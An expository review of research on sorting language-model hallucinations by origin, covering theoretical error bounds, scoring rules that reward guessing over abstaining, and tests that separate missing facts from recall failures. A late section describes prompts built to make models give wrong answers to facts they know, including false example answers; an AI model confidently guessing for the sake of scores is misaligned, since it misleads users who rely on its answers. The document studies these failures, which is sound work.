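# Sorting AI falsehoods by origin: fabrication, stale knowledge, inherited error and misreasoning

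## What the four origins are and what a claim of origin asserts

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and some of their answers are false. Researchers usually call such answers *hallucinations*, a term for plausible output that is false or unsupported. The term doesn't specify how the falsehood arose. The model may have made the content up, the fact may have changed since the developers gathered the training text, the training text may have been wrong to begin with, or the model may have reasoned incorrectly from true information. People who want to repair a system, or to judge how far to trust it, often need to know which of these happened, and they cannot tell from the false sentence alone.

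In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting each next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the stage in which a model acquires its knowledge of the world, its grammar and its capacity to reason. Information held in the weights is called *parametric knowledge*. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on sample instructions with good responses and on human preferences between rival answers, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, the *knowledge cutoff*, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. Many systems therefore fetch documents from the web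 or a database and place them beside the user's question. The model can then draw on both its weights and these *retrieved documents*, and either can be wrong where the other is right.

### The four origins and retrieval failure

*Fabrication* is false content with no basis in the training text or the supplied documents. *Stale knowledge* is a statement that was true when the training text was written but is no longer true. An *inherited error* is a falsehood that the model reproduces from its training text. *Misreasoning* is a false conclusion that the model reaches through faulty inference from true premises. Systems that search can also have a *retrieval failure*, in which the search does not return the document needed to answer the question.

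A wrong answer by itself provides little evidence of its origin. In an invented example, a ferry company called the Hestvik Line has its head office in the Norwegian town of Ålesund. A user asks where the head office is, and the model answers "Bergen".

| Origin | How "Bergen" could arise | What would have made the answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No training text gives the location, and Bergen is a likely guess for a Norwegian shipping firm. | Training text that gives Ålesund often enough for the model to learn it |
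| Stale knowledge | The office was in Bergen until the company moved it, after the cutoff. | A question asked before the move, or training text that runs past it |
| Inherited error | A travel guide wrongly put the office in Bergen, and many websites copied the guide. | A guide, and copies, that give Ålesund |
| Misreasoning | The model has two true premises: the office stands at the northern end of the ferry route, and the route joins Bergen and Ålesund. It takes Bergen for the northern end. | A correct inference, since Ålesund lies to the north |
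| Retrieval failure | The search returns a page about a different company with a similar name, which does have its office in Bergen. | A search that returns the Hestvik Line's own page |

Retrieval failure covers only errors in the search. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a system that retrieves the right page on the Eiffel Tower, which gives the height as 330 metres (1,083 feet), but answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. The search succeeded, but the model drew a false conclusion from a true document, so the error is misreasoning.

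### Origin as a counterfactual claim

The right-hand column of the table shows what each claim of origin asserts. Calling "Bergen" an inherited error means claiming that the model would have answered "Ålesund" if the guide and its copies had given Ålesund. This is the but-for test of causation, which says that event A caused event B if B would not have happened without A. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) traces the test to David Hume. Finding the travel guide in the training text is good evidence for the claim, but the claim is about a model trained on different text, and usually nobody has trained that model.

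Stale knowledge differs slightly from the other rows, where the imagined change alters the output. If the user had asked before the office moved, the output would have been the same, but true. A claim of stale knowledge is therefore partly about history, and an investigator who learns that the office was never in Bergen can rule it out without examining the model.

It also matters which change one imagines. Suppose that someone deletes the travel guide and its copies instead of correcting them, and that no other text mentions the head office. Without any text to draw on, the model may well guess Bergen. The answer would then survive the guide's removal, even though the guide was its original source. Writers on causation call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In the closely related case of overdetermination, two causes both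 operate and either would have been enough. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who gets a tan in Rome and also visits a tanning salon. The Roman sun would still have tanned her without the salon, yet one may want to count the salon as a cause.

Language models that search can easily end up in Alice's position. If the weights hold "Bergen" and the search also returns an old page with "Bergen" on it, correcting only the page or retraining only the model may not change the answer. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, study both structures in formal models of argument to determine what made a given argument acceptable. Their method changes several factors at once and can hold chosen others at their actual values. For the ferry company, an investigator would have to correct the page and the training text together. So if changing one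 factor leaves the output the same, that factor may still have contributed to it.

Even a plain fabrication has two but-for causes, the gap in the training text and the fact that the model answered at all. Huang and colleagues point out that conventional fine-tuning, a part of post-training, makes models complete every response and gives them no way to express uncertainty. If post-training had taught the model to abstain, it would have given no false answer, though no true one either. Calling the answer a "fabrication" attributes it to the gap, but a developer could just as reasonably blame the post-training.

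### Where origins overlap

Sources in the training text contradict each other, and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list such conflicts among the causes of false output. Suppose that forty web pages put the Hestvik Line in Bergen, five correctly put it in Ålesund, and a model answers "Bergen". If the forty pages were always wrong, the answer is an inherited error. But the training text also contained the truth, and more copies of it might have corrected the answer without the removal of any false pages. If the forty pages instead date from before a move that happened well before the cutoff, the answer is stale knowledge, even though the training text also contained news of the move.

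The four kinds of error also arise at different stages. An inherited error starts with whoever wrote the source text, knowledge goes stale as time passes, and misreasoning happens while the model produces its answer. One answer can combine several of these faults, as when a search returns an outdated page and the model then misreads it. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) describe causes as chains that run from a root (such as low-quality data) through a trigger (such as a question for which the model has no evidence) to the visible error. They conclude from a reading of 30 studies that hallucinations rarely come from a single isolated mechanism. This is a reasonable expectation about false outputs in general, but not a measured frequency.

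### Recall failure

The four names describe where the false content came from, not what happened to the correct answer. Suppose the training text gave Ålesund, the weights contain this fact, and the model still answers "Bergen". This is a *recall failure*, a wrong answer about a fact that the weights encode. "Bergen" may be a guess, a copied mistake or an answer that was once true, so a recall failure can coincide with several of the origins and is not a fifth origin.

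*Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) describes something close to this, which it calls "immemorization". ChatGPT failed some questions that Wikipedia answers, even though its pretraining text included Wikipedia. Training may never have stored the facts in the weights, or it may have stored them and the questions failed to elicit them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, because a stored fact that no prompt reaches looks the same as a missing one. They also surveyed 24 first authors on hallucination papers, and 19 considered the most important question to be whether the model lacks the fact or has it and uses it wrongly.

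The boundary with misreasoning is no clearer. Both *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* and Huang and colleagues classify the "reversal curse" as a reasoning failure. A model with this problem has learned "A is B" but may fail on the same fact put as "B is A", so it can name a man's mother but not that woman's son. This could equally be called a recall failure, if the weights store the fact in a form that the model can retrieve from only one of the two questions.

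### Sorting by symptom

Most published classifications sort falsehoods by what is wrong with the text rather than by origin. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, "hallucination" first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summaries then made it standard to distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source document, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something that the source cannot confirm but that may be true. Huang and colleagues replaced this pair with *factuality* errors, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, and *faithfulness* errors, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the output's own logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations into conflicts with the input, with the model's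 earlier output, and with established facts.

All of these schemes compare the output with some reference. "They classify the *text*," according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The label therefore changes when the reference does. Liu, Gangal and their co-authors imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher studying summaries would count this answer as an error, but one studying general question answering would not.

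An origin is a fact about how the output was produced, so comparing the output with a reference does not reveal it. Every "Bergen" in the table is a factual contradiction in the scheme of Huang and colleagues. If the model writes out its steps, the misreasoned one may also count as a "logical inconsistency", but if the model gives only the answer, it can't be told apart from the rest. Their survey uses the false claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as an example of both a symptom, an error about the relation between two things, and a cause, an "imitative falsehood" copied from the training data. They could get from the symptom to the cause only by assuming something about what the training data contained.

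Labels that mention time are especially easy to misread. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports that "temporal disorientation" accounts for 12% of identified cases, and illustrates it with the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won it, so the claim was never true and cannot be stale knowledge. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how common stale knowledge is. Huang and colleagues include a similar case under up-to-date knowledge, in which a model asked about the 2024 US election answers that Michelle Obama is running. They note that questions from beyond the cutoff can draw either invented facts or answers that used to be correct.

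Some authors have tried to link symptoms more closely to their causes. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) objects that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses where an error comes from with the standard for judging it. For example, a model that dates Google's founding to 1998 when the supplied text gives 2001 is factually correct but unfaithful to its input. However, the paper's own definition of extrinsic hallucination covers both fabrication and misrecall of training material, which a diagnosis would have to keep apart.

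Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge hallucination against the training data. In their example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024, after the Paris games, that answer was false, but they do not count it as hallucination because it agreed with the training data. Under the same rule, inherited errors do not count either. This separates stale knowledge and inherited error from fabrication, but applying the rule requires knowing what the training data held. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, which is plausible. However, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that, for several widely used question sets, nobody has generally established whether the pretraining data could answer all the questions.

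Surveys also list causes. The list closest to the four origins, in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, has missing knowledge, outdated information and reasoning failure, and a separate group for search-related faults. Its causes within the model do not include false training text. Zhang and colleagues include it but group it with missing knowledge, which puts inherited error and fabrication in the same class. *HACK* (2025) lists staleness of information among the dimensions used in earlier classifications. These lists establish what can go wrong, but assigning a particular answer to one of the causes takes evidence about that answer.

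Different kinds of evidence help distinguish different origins. Mathematical theory can help show whether to expect fabrication even when the training text is accurate. Rewording a question can reveal a recall failure if one version brings out the truth. Searching the training text, the basis for a scheme of error types A, B and C, can separate inherited error from fabrication, and experiments with planted facts can test whether a document affected the output. Measurements inside the network can help show whether the weights held the truth. Dated questions can separate stale knowledge from invention about recent events. Changing the supplied documents can locate a retrieval failure, and checking each inference separately from the facts it uses can isolate misreasoning.

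## Theory: why false statements arise even from accurate training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads a model to generate some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They also argue that these errors persist after post-training because the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

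### From generating statements to classifying them

The proof links the task of generating true statements to the task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a rough classifier by labelling a statement "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and "invalid" otherwise. If this classifier makes many mistakes on some subject, the model must also generate many falsehoods about it, provided that the model fits the training text in a sense explained below.

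Suppose there is a finite set of plausible statements, each of them either valid or an error. The training text is a sample from a source, which produces each statement x with probability p(x) and never produces an error. The trained model generates x with probability q(x). To test the classifier, draw half of the statements from the source and half at random from the errors. The bound is then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

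- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors. The classifier's threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Add up the probabilities of all statements above the threshold, once using q and once using p, and δ is the difference between the two totals.

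The classifier can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, and so more than twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects true statements, the model has given each of them a probability no higher than that threshold. Suppose these rejected truths make up 30% of what the source produces. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its output at or below the threshold. True statements in that range can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of the 30% is false.

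For example, if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier then rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 363/364, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

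The bound is only informative if δ is small. Forecasters are usually called calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they predict a 70% chance. A small δ is a weaker condition because it concerns only one threshold, and even the uninformed model in the birthday example satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. Pretraining minimises a loss that penalises low probabilities on the training text, and if δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce that loss further. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

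"Calibration" also commonly refers to how well a model's confidence reflects whether it is correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use this sense when they classify confident hallucination as *mis*calibration. Their claim is compatible with the theorem, because a model can distribute probability over birthdays as the theorem requires and still state one of them without any sign of doubt.

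A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits the training text poorly, so δ is large. The same is true of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise abstains. The theorem therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate.

### The singleton rate

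A model can learn to recognise valid spellings it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a million people's birthdays does not help it predict another person's. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a bound for such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later paper extends the bound to models that answer questions and can abstain, assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others.

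The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays).

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern 4 million well-known people, each mentioned several times, and the other 20 million concern people mentioned only once. The singleton rate is the share of statements, not people, that are singletons, so it is 20% even though five in six people appear only once. The two correction terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If δ is zero and users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them, at least 18.0% of the model's answers will be false. Kalai and colleagues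 also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most 20.1% here, so the lower bound is nearly tight. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the lower bound would fall to 7.7%.

The proof does not require the model to get the singletons wrong. The algorithm just mentioned memorises every birthday in the text, including those that appear once, and guesses only about people whose birthdays never appear. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing. If a large share of a sample consists of things seen only once, further sampling would probably turn up many new things, and Alan Turing's estimate of the probability that the next one is new is that share. The theorem therefore predicts fabrications about facts absent from the text. An error about a fact that the text states once needs another explanation, and there is evidence that models often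 store such rare facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 5,000 samples from a set of 20,000 film facts, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. When they made more facts appear only once, the models generated more false combinations. They then gave extra weight to some training examples while keeping the singleton rate the same. This increased miscalibration and reduced falsehoods, as the theory predicts. They also found the link between singletons and falsehoods in large language models given the facts in the prompt, but neither experiment involved pretraining a large model.

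### Other sources of error

A classifier might fail for reasons other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues list the following, and say that several can combine in one error.

| Source of error | Their example | Closest origin |
|---|---|---|
| Poor model | DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process chunks of words rather than letters. | Misreasoning, since the word is in the question |
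| Hard computation | A user asks for the decryption of a coded message, which no feasible computation can provide. | Misreasoning if the model attempts the calculation, fabrication if it makes up a message |
| Shift between training and use | A user asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlike the training questions. | Misreasoning in this example; stale knowledge if the world itself has changed |
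| Errors in the data | The model repeats a conspiracy theory from its training text. | Inherited error |

The match is loose because these are reasons why a model fails, not origins of particular falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues do not formally analyze errors in the data. They expect such errors to raise the error rate above their bound, and note that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions.

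### The incentive to guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention lower than an answer with factual errors.

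*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, reports results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers.

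They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is correct with probability c, its expected score is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c exceeds t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which does not fit its own formula.) If a model is 60% sure of a birthday, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Setting t to zero restores ordinary scoring, under which it should answer in both cases.

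To see how scoring affects whether a fix looks worthwhile, the 2026 paper tested a simple one on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the fix than without it at every error penalty tested. Without the fix, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

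This supports the claim that ordinary scoring makes such fixes look bad. It is weaker evidence that scoring causes models to guess, since nobody trained one model under each rule and compared them. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also describes scoring's influence as indirect, through the incentives that tests create. Users rarely state a threshold in their questions, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still guess too often in ordinary use.

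### From an error rate to a single error

The theorem shows that a false answer is not, by itself, evidence of bad training data. It can't show how common each origin is, because the assumptions behind the singleton bound make every error a fabrication. All the training text is true, which excludes inherited error. The correct answers never change, which excludes stale knowledge. Each answer is independent of the rest, so none can be inferred from the others, which excludes misreasoning.

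Real training text violates all three assumptions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 birthdays, 250 of them false, and the singleton rate suggests a minimum of 180. That estimate doesn't show that any particular one of the 250 is a fabrication, or guarantee that 180 of them are. Some may be copied mistakes, and an investigator would have to check what the training text said about each person to find out.

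The kind of fact a model gets wrong is also not enough to identify the cause of the error. Kalai and colleagues point out that academic references usually appear in several places, such as journals and personal web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for making up references. This is consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may represent references less reliably than a database would. A model may therefore invent a reference even when the real one appeared repeatedly in its training text.

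GPT-5-mini also illustrates the earlier point that a fabrication has two causes and would not have happened without both. Under instructions that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and false ones by 55.9. The weights and the questions were the same, so the gaps in its knowledge had not changed. For most of the additional false answers, a developer could blame either those gaps or the instruction to guess.

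### Later theory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to escape the original result. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. Under the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, and more training data alone does not prevent this. The key assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which suits birthdays but not conclusions that a model could work out from its training text. "Hallucination" here means any statement that the source of the training text would never produce, so a falsehood in the source counts as a fact. The result therefore explains nothing about inherited error and little about misreasoning.

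Two other theoretical papers address different questions. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study idealised generators that are allowed to keep making errors forever at a limited rate, and show that allowing a higher rate makes it possible to generate more collections of languages. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that, under certain conditions, combining a model's internal components produces more confidence than the components justify. Karpowicz notes that the resulting answer may still be true, so this is not a theorem about falsehood.

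Frequency in the training text can also cause errors about facts that a model knows. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may pick Einstein because the training text so often links him with relativity. Under their theorem, a model can choose the more common association even when the question rules it out. However, the theorem assumes that the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is most of what it is meant to explain. Their experiments are better evidence. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many errors occurred even though the model answered the relevant factual questions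 correctly when asked them separately.

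## Tests from outside: rewording questions and restoring the original context

If a model answers a question wrongly but gives the right answer when someone words it differently, its weights probably contain the fact. Investigators can therefore look for recall failures by questioning alone, which is useful because the companies behind the most capable models keep the weights and training text private. A model that answers wrongly for every wording tried is harder to diagnose, because it may lack the fact or nobody may have found the wording that brings it out.

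Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, approach this case by showing the model a passage like the one from which it probably learned the fact. They call a missing fact an empty shelf, and a stored fact that the model cannot recall a lost key. Their example question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis). A model may get this wrong but still supply the club's name when it reads a passage about the band's early days.

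### Encoding and knowing

Calderon and colleagues take their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training text. Each fact links two things that appear in order in a passage, such as Oasis and then the Boardwalk. A *direct* question asks for the second thing, and a *reverse* question asks for the first.

Two tests restore the original context. In one, the model gets the passage up to the point where "the Boardwalk" should appear, and continues it. In the other, it gets the same passage with a question in place of the unfinished sentence. Four more tests give the model only a question. In two of them, the question is where Oasis played their first gig, worded once like the passage and once in everyday language. In the other two, the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, worded in the same two ways.

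The model takes each test eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The grade g(q) for a test q is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Answers that are too vague to judge do not count. If five answers are correct, two are incorrect and one is vague, the grade is 5/7, or 71%. The model passes if the grade is above 50%. The two central definitions are then:

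- A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the passage.
- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of the tests that leave the passage out.

Many recent models can write out intermediate text before they answer, which developers call *thinking*. Calderon and colleagues switch this off for the encoding tests, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They run the knowledge tests both with and without it. The combinations give five "knowledge profiles", shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of the models.

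| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Knows the fact? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

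Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly in seven of eight attempts. It also names the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, but it answers "The Stone Roses" when asked which band first played there, so it encodes the fact but does not know it. If thinking leads it to "Oasis", the profile is recall with thinking; otherwise it is recall failure. If the model had also failed both tests with the passage, the profile would have been encoding failure.

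### What the models could recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts, and collected more than four million answers. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models they tested, encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite encoding them, and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. Of the facts that GPT-5 still did not know, three quarters were recall failures and the rest were encoding failures.

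Smaller models encoded far fewer facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves storage more than access. But recall failures can occur only for encoded facts, and the larger model encodes far more. Among encoded facts, the share recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%, so recall improved too.

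The results for rare facts are relevant to singletons, the facts that the training text states exactly once. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Errors about obscure subjects are therefore often not due to missing facts, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page. Page views are an imperfect measure of rarity, however, because a page with few readers may still exist in many copies, so these facts are not necessarily singletons.

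Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Two surveys classified this problem, the reversal curse, as a reasoning failure. When Calderon and colleagues put the questions in multiple-choice form with four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and reverse questions were easier for nine models. A model that can pick Oasis from four bands has some link from the club to the band, even if it cannot produce the name unaided. This supports calling the curse a recall failure, although a model can sometimes choose correctly by ruling out the other options.

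Changing the wording alone made no significant difference to overall pass rates in any of 104 comparisons between the close and the everyday versions of a question. A model's answers about individual facts could still have changed, since its pass rate would stay the same if it gained as many facts as it lost.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passages have a median length of 100 words, which may be enough context to help a model guess. Suppose a model has never stored where Oasis first played. The passage mentions that the band formed in Manchester around 1991, and the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club that put on new bands. The model might then complete the sentence correctly, and the test would count the fact as encoded.

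Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing facts that are easy to guess. For example, their instructions rule out a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg and leaves the reader to supply "South Africa". But Gemini-2.5-Pro made these decisions, and its judgments about what is guessable do not measure how often models guess. The smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, which is some reassurance that the passages do not give the answer away to every fluent model. However, a larger model has more related knowledge to guess from. A better check would use passages about events after a model's cutoff. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it can guess or infer the answer.

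In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show how to handle this problem, using a much smaller hint. They supplied the first *token* (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer and let the model finish. They tested 16 openly available models on three sets of English questions. Where the answer was longer than one token, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random token made accuracy worse, so the benefit did not come merely from starting the answer for the model.

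The hint could still have helped the models guess. If a model wrongly places the Hestvik Line in Bergen and a researcher supplies "Ål", the model can produce "Ålesund" from the names of Norwegian towns alone. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a correction does not prove that the model encoded the fact, so they call such errors "cue-recoverable". They then compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct ones with higher confidence. Since both kinds of hint narrow the options similarly, the difference suggests that the models had stored some link between the question and the right answer. WikiProfile has no equivalent control for its passages.

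### An uneven standard

The two definitions also make a gap between encoding and knowing likely. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. Calderon and colleagues intend this contrast, reasoning that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas real knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. But the different thresholds make the size of the gap hard to interpret.

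A model that had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others and with or without the passage, would be counted as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. These figures are not far from GPT-5's. Real results are not independent, because a model that fails on a fact in one wording tends to fail on it in others, so the real effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues show that their conclusions hold when the pass mark rises from 50% to as much as 99%, but a model still needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact and all four of the others to know it.

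The comparison between rare and popular facts has the same weakness. In the imagined model, a drop in the chance of passing from 93% to 77% would reduce encoding from 99.5% to 95%, but knowing from 75% to 35%. The comparison between direct and reverse questions is fairer, since the model had to pass two wordings in each direction. One could measure the effect of the passage itself by comparing how often a model passes the same direct question with and without it.

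There is good evidence that strong models often fail to produce facts that they can produce elsewhere. The estimate that recall accounts for most of their remaining failures is less certain. That estimate is also a share of facts, not of wrong answers, so a model that passes three of the four questions about a fact and fails the last has a recall failure on that fact, even though most of its answers about it may be right.

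### Stale and false sources

WikiProfile cannot reveal stale knowledge, because its facts were chosen to stay the same over time. The instructions exclude median household income in the United States if the passage gives no year, but allow a company's sales in 2018. The benchmark also cannot reveal errors inherited from Wikipedia, because answers are checked against Wikipedia itself. If a Wikipedia page named the wrong club and a model repeated the mistake, the model would pass. The facts also take only one step to state, which leaves little room for misreasoning.

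Like a recall failure, an encoding failure can accompany falsehoods of more than one origin. If a model's weights lack the fact about Oasis and it answers "The Stone Roses", it may have guessed a famous Manchester band or copied a mistake from a music website, and the profile would be the same in both cases.

### Errors with and without the knowledge

Rewording can also start from facts that a model reliably gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that make a model get such facts wrong. They call these errors HK+ (hallucination with knowledge) and use HK− for errors about facts that the model lacks. In their experiments, they counted any answer that differed from the one listed in the question set as a hallucination.

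Simhi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two large collections of trivia and search questions. Each model first answered every question six times, after reading three other questions with correct answers. One answer used the model's most likely token at each step, and the other five involved some randomness. If all six were wrong, they labelled the error HK−. If all six were right, they concluded that the model had the knowledge and asked the question again with a different prompt. A wrong answer this time counted as HK+. They set aside the questions with mixed results, about 3% to 5% of the total.

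The second prompt took one of four forms:

- an instruction to give accurate answers
- a request written in the voice of an invented person
- a story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test
- three other questions with false answers.

The false answers caused the most errors, on 11% to 24% of the questions that a model had previously answered correctly six times. The other prompts caused errors on 4% to 14%. Even the prompt requesting accuracy caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. However, that prompt contained only one example question instead of three, so the instruction may not have been the cause.

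To check that the labels were meaningful, Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but only 1% to 3% of HK− errors. The difference is large, but the labelling method makes some difference almost inevitable. The model has already answered every HK+ question correctly under another prompt and has failed every HK− question six times, so changing the prompt should correct more of the HK+ errors whatever their cause.

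HK− is also weaker evidence of a missing fact than its name suggests. If a model fails the question about the Boardwalk six times, the error is labelled HK−. But the same model may complete the Wikipedia passage correctly, and Calderon and colleagues would then say that it encodes the fact. Both results can be valid because Calderon and colleagues accept a correct answer given with help, while the HK− test uses only the bare question. Simhi and colleagues' extra sentence corrected a few HK− errors, which they attribute to wrong labels. Kim and colleagues classify an answer as confabulation if it stays wrong across many prompts, so their results also depend on which prompts they try.

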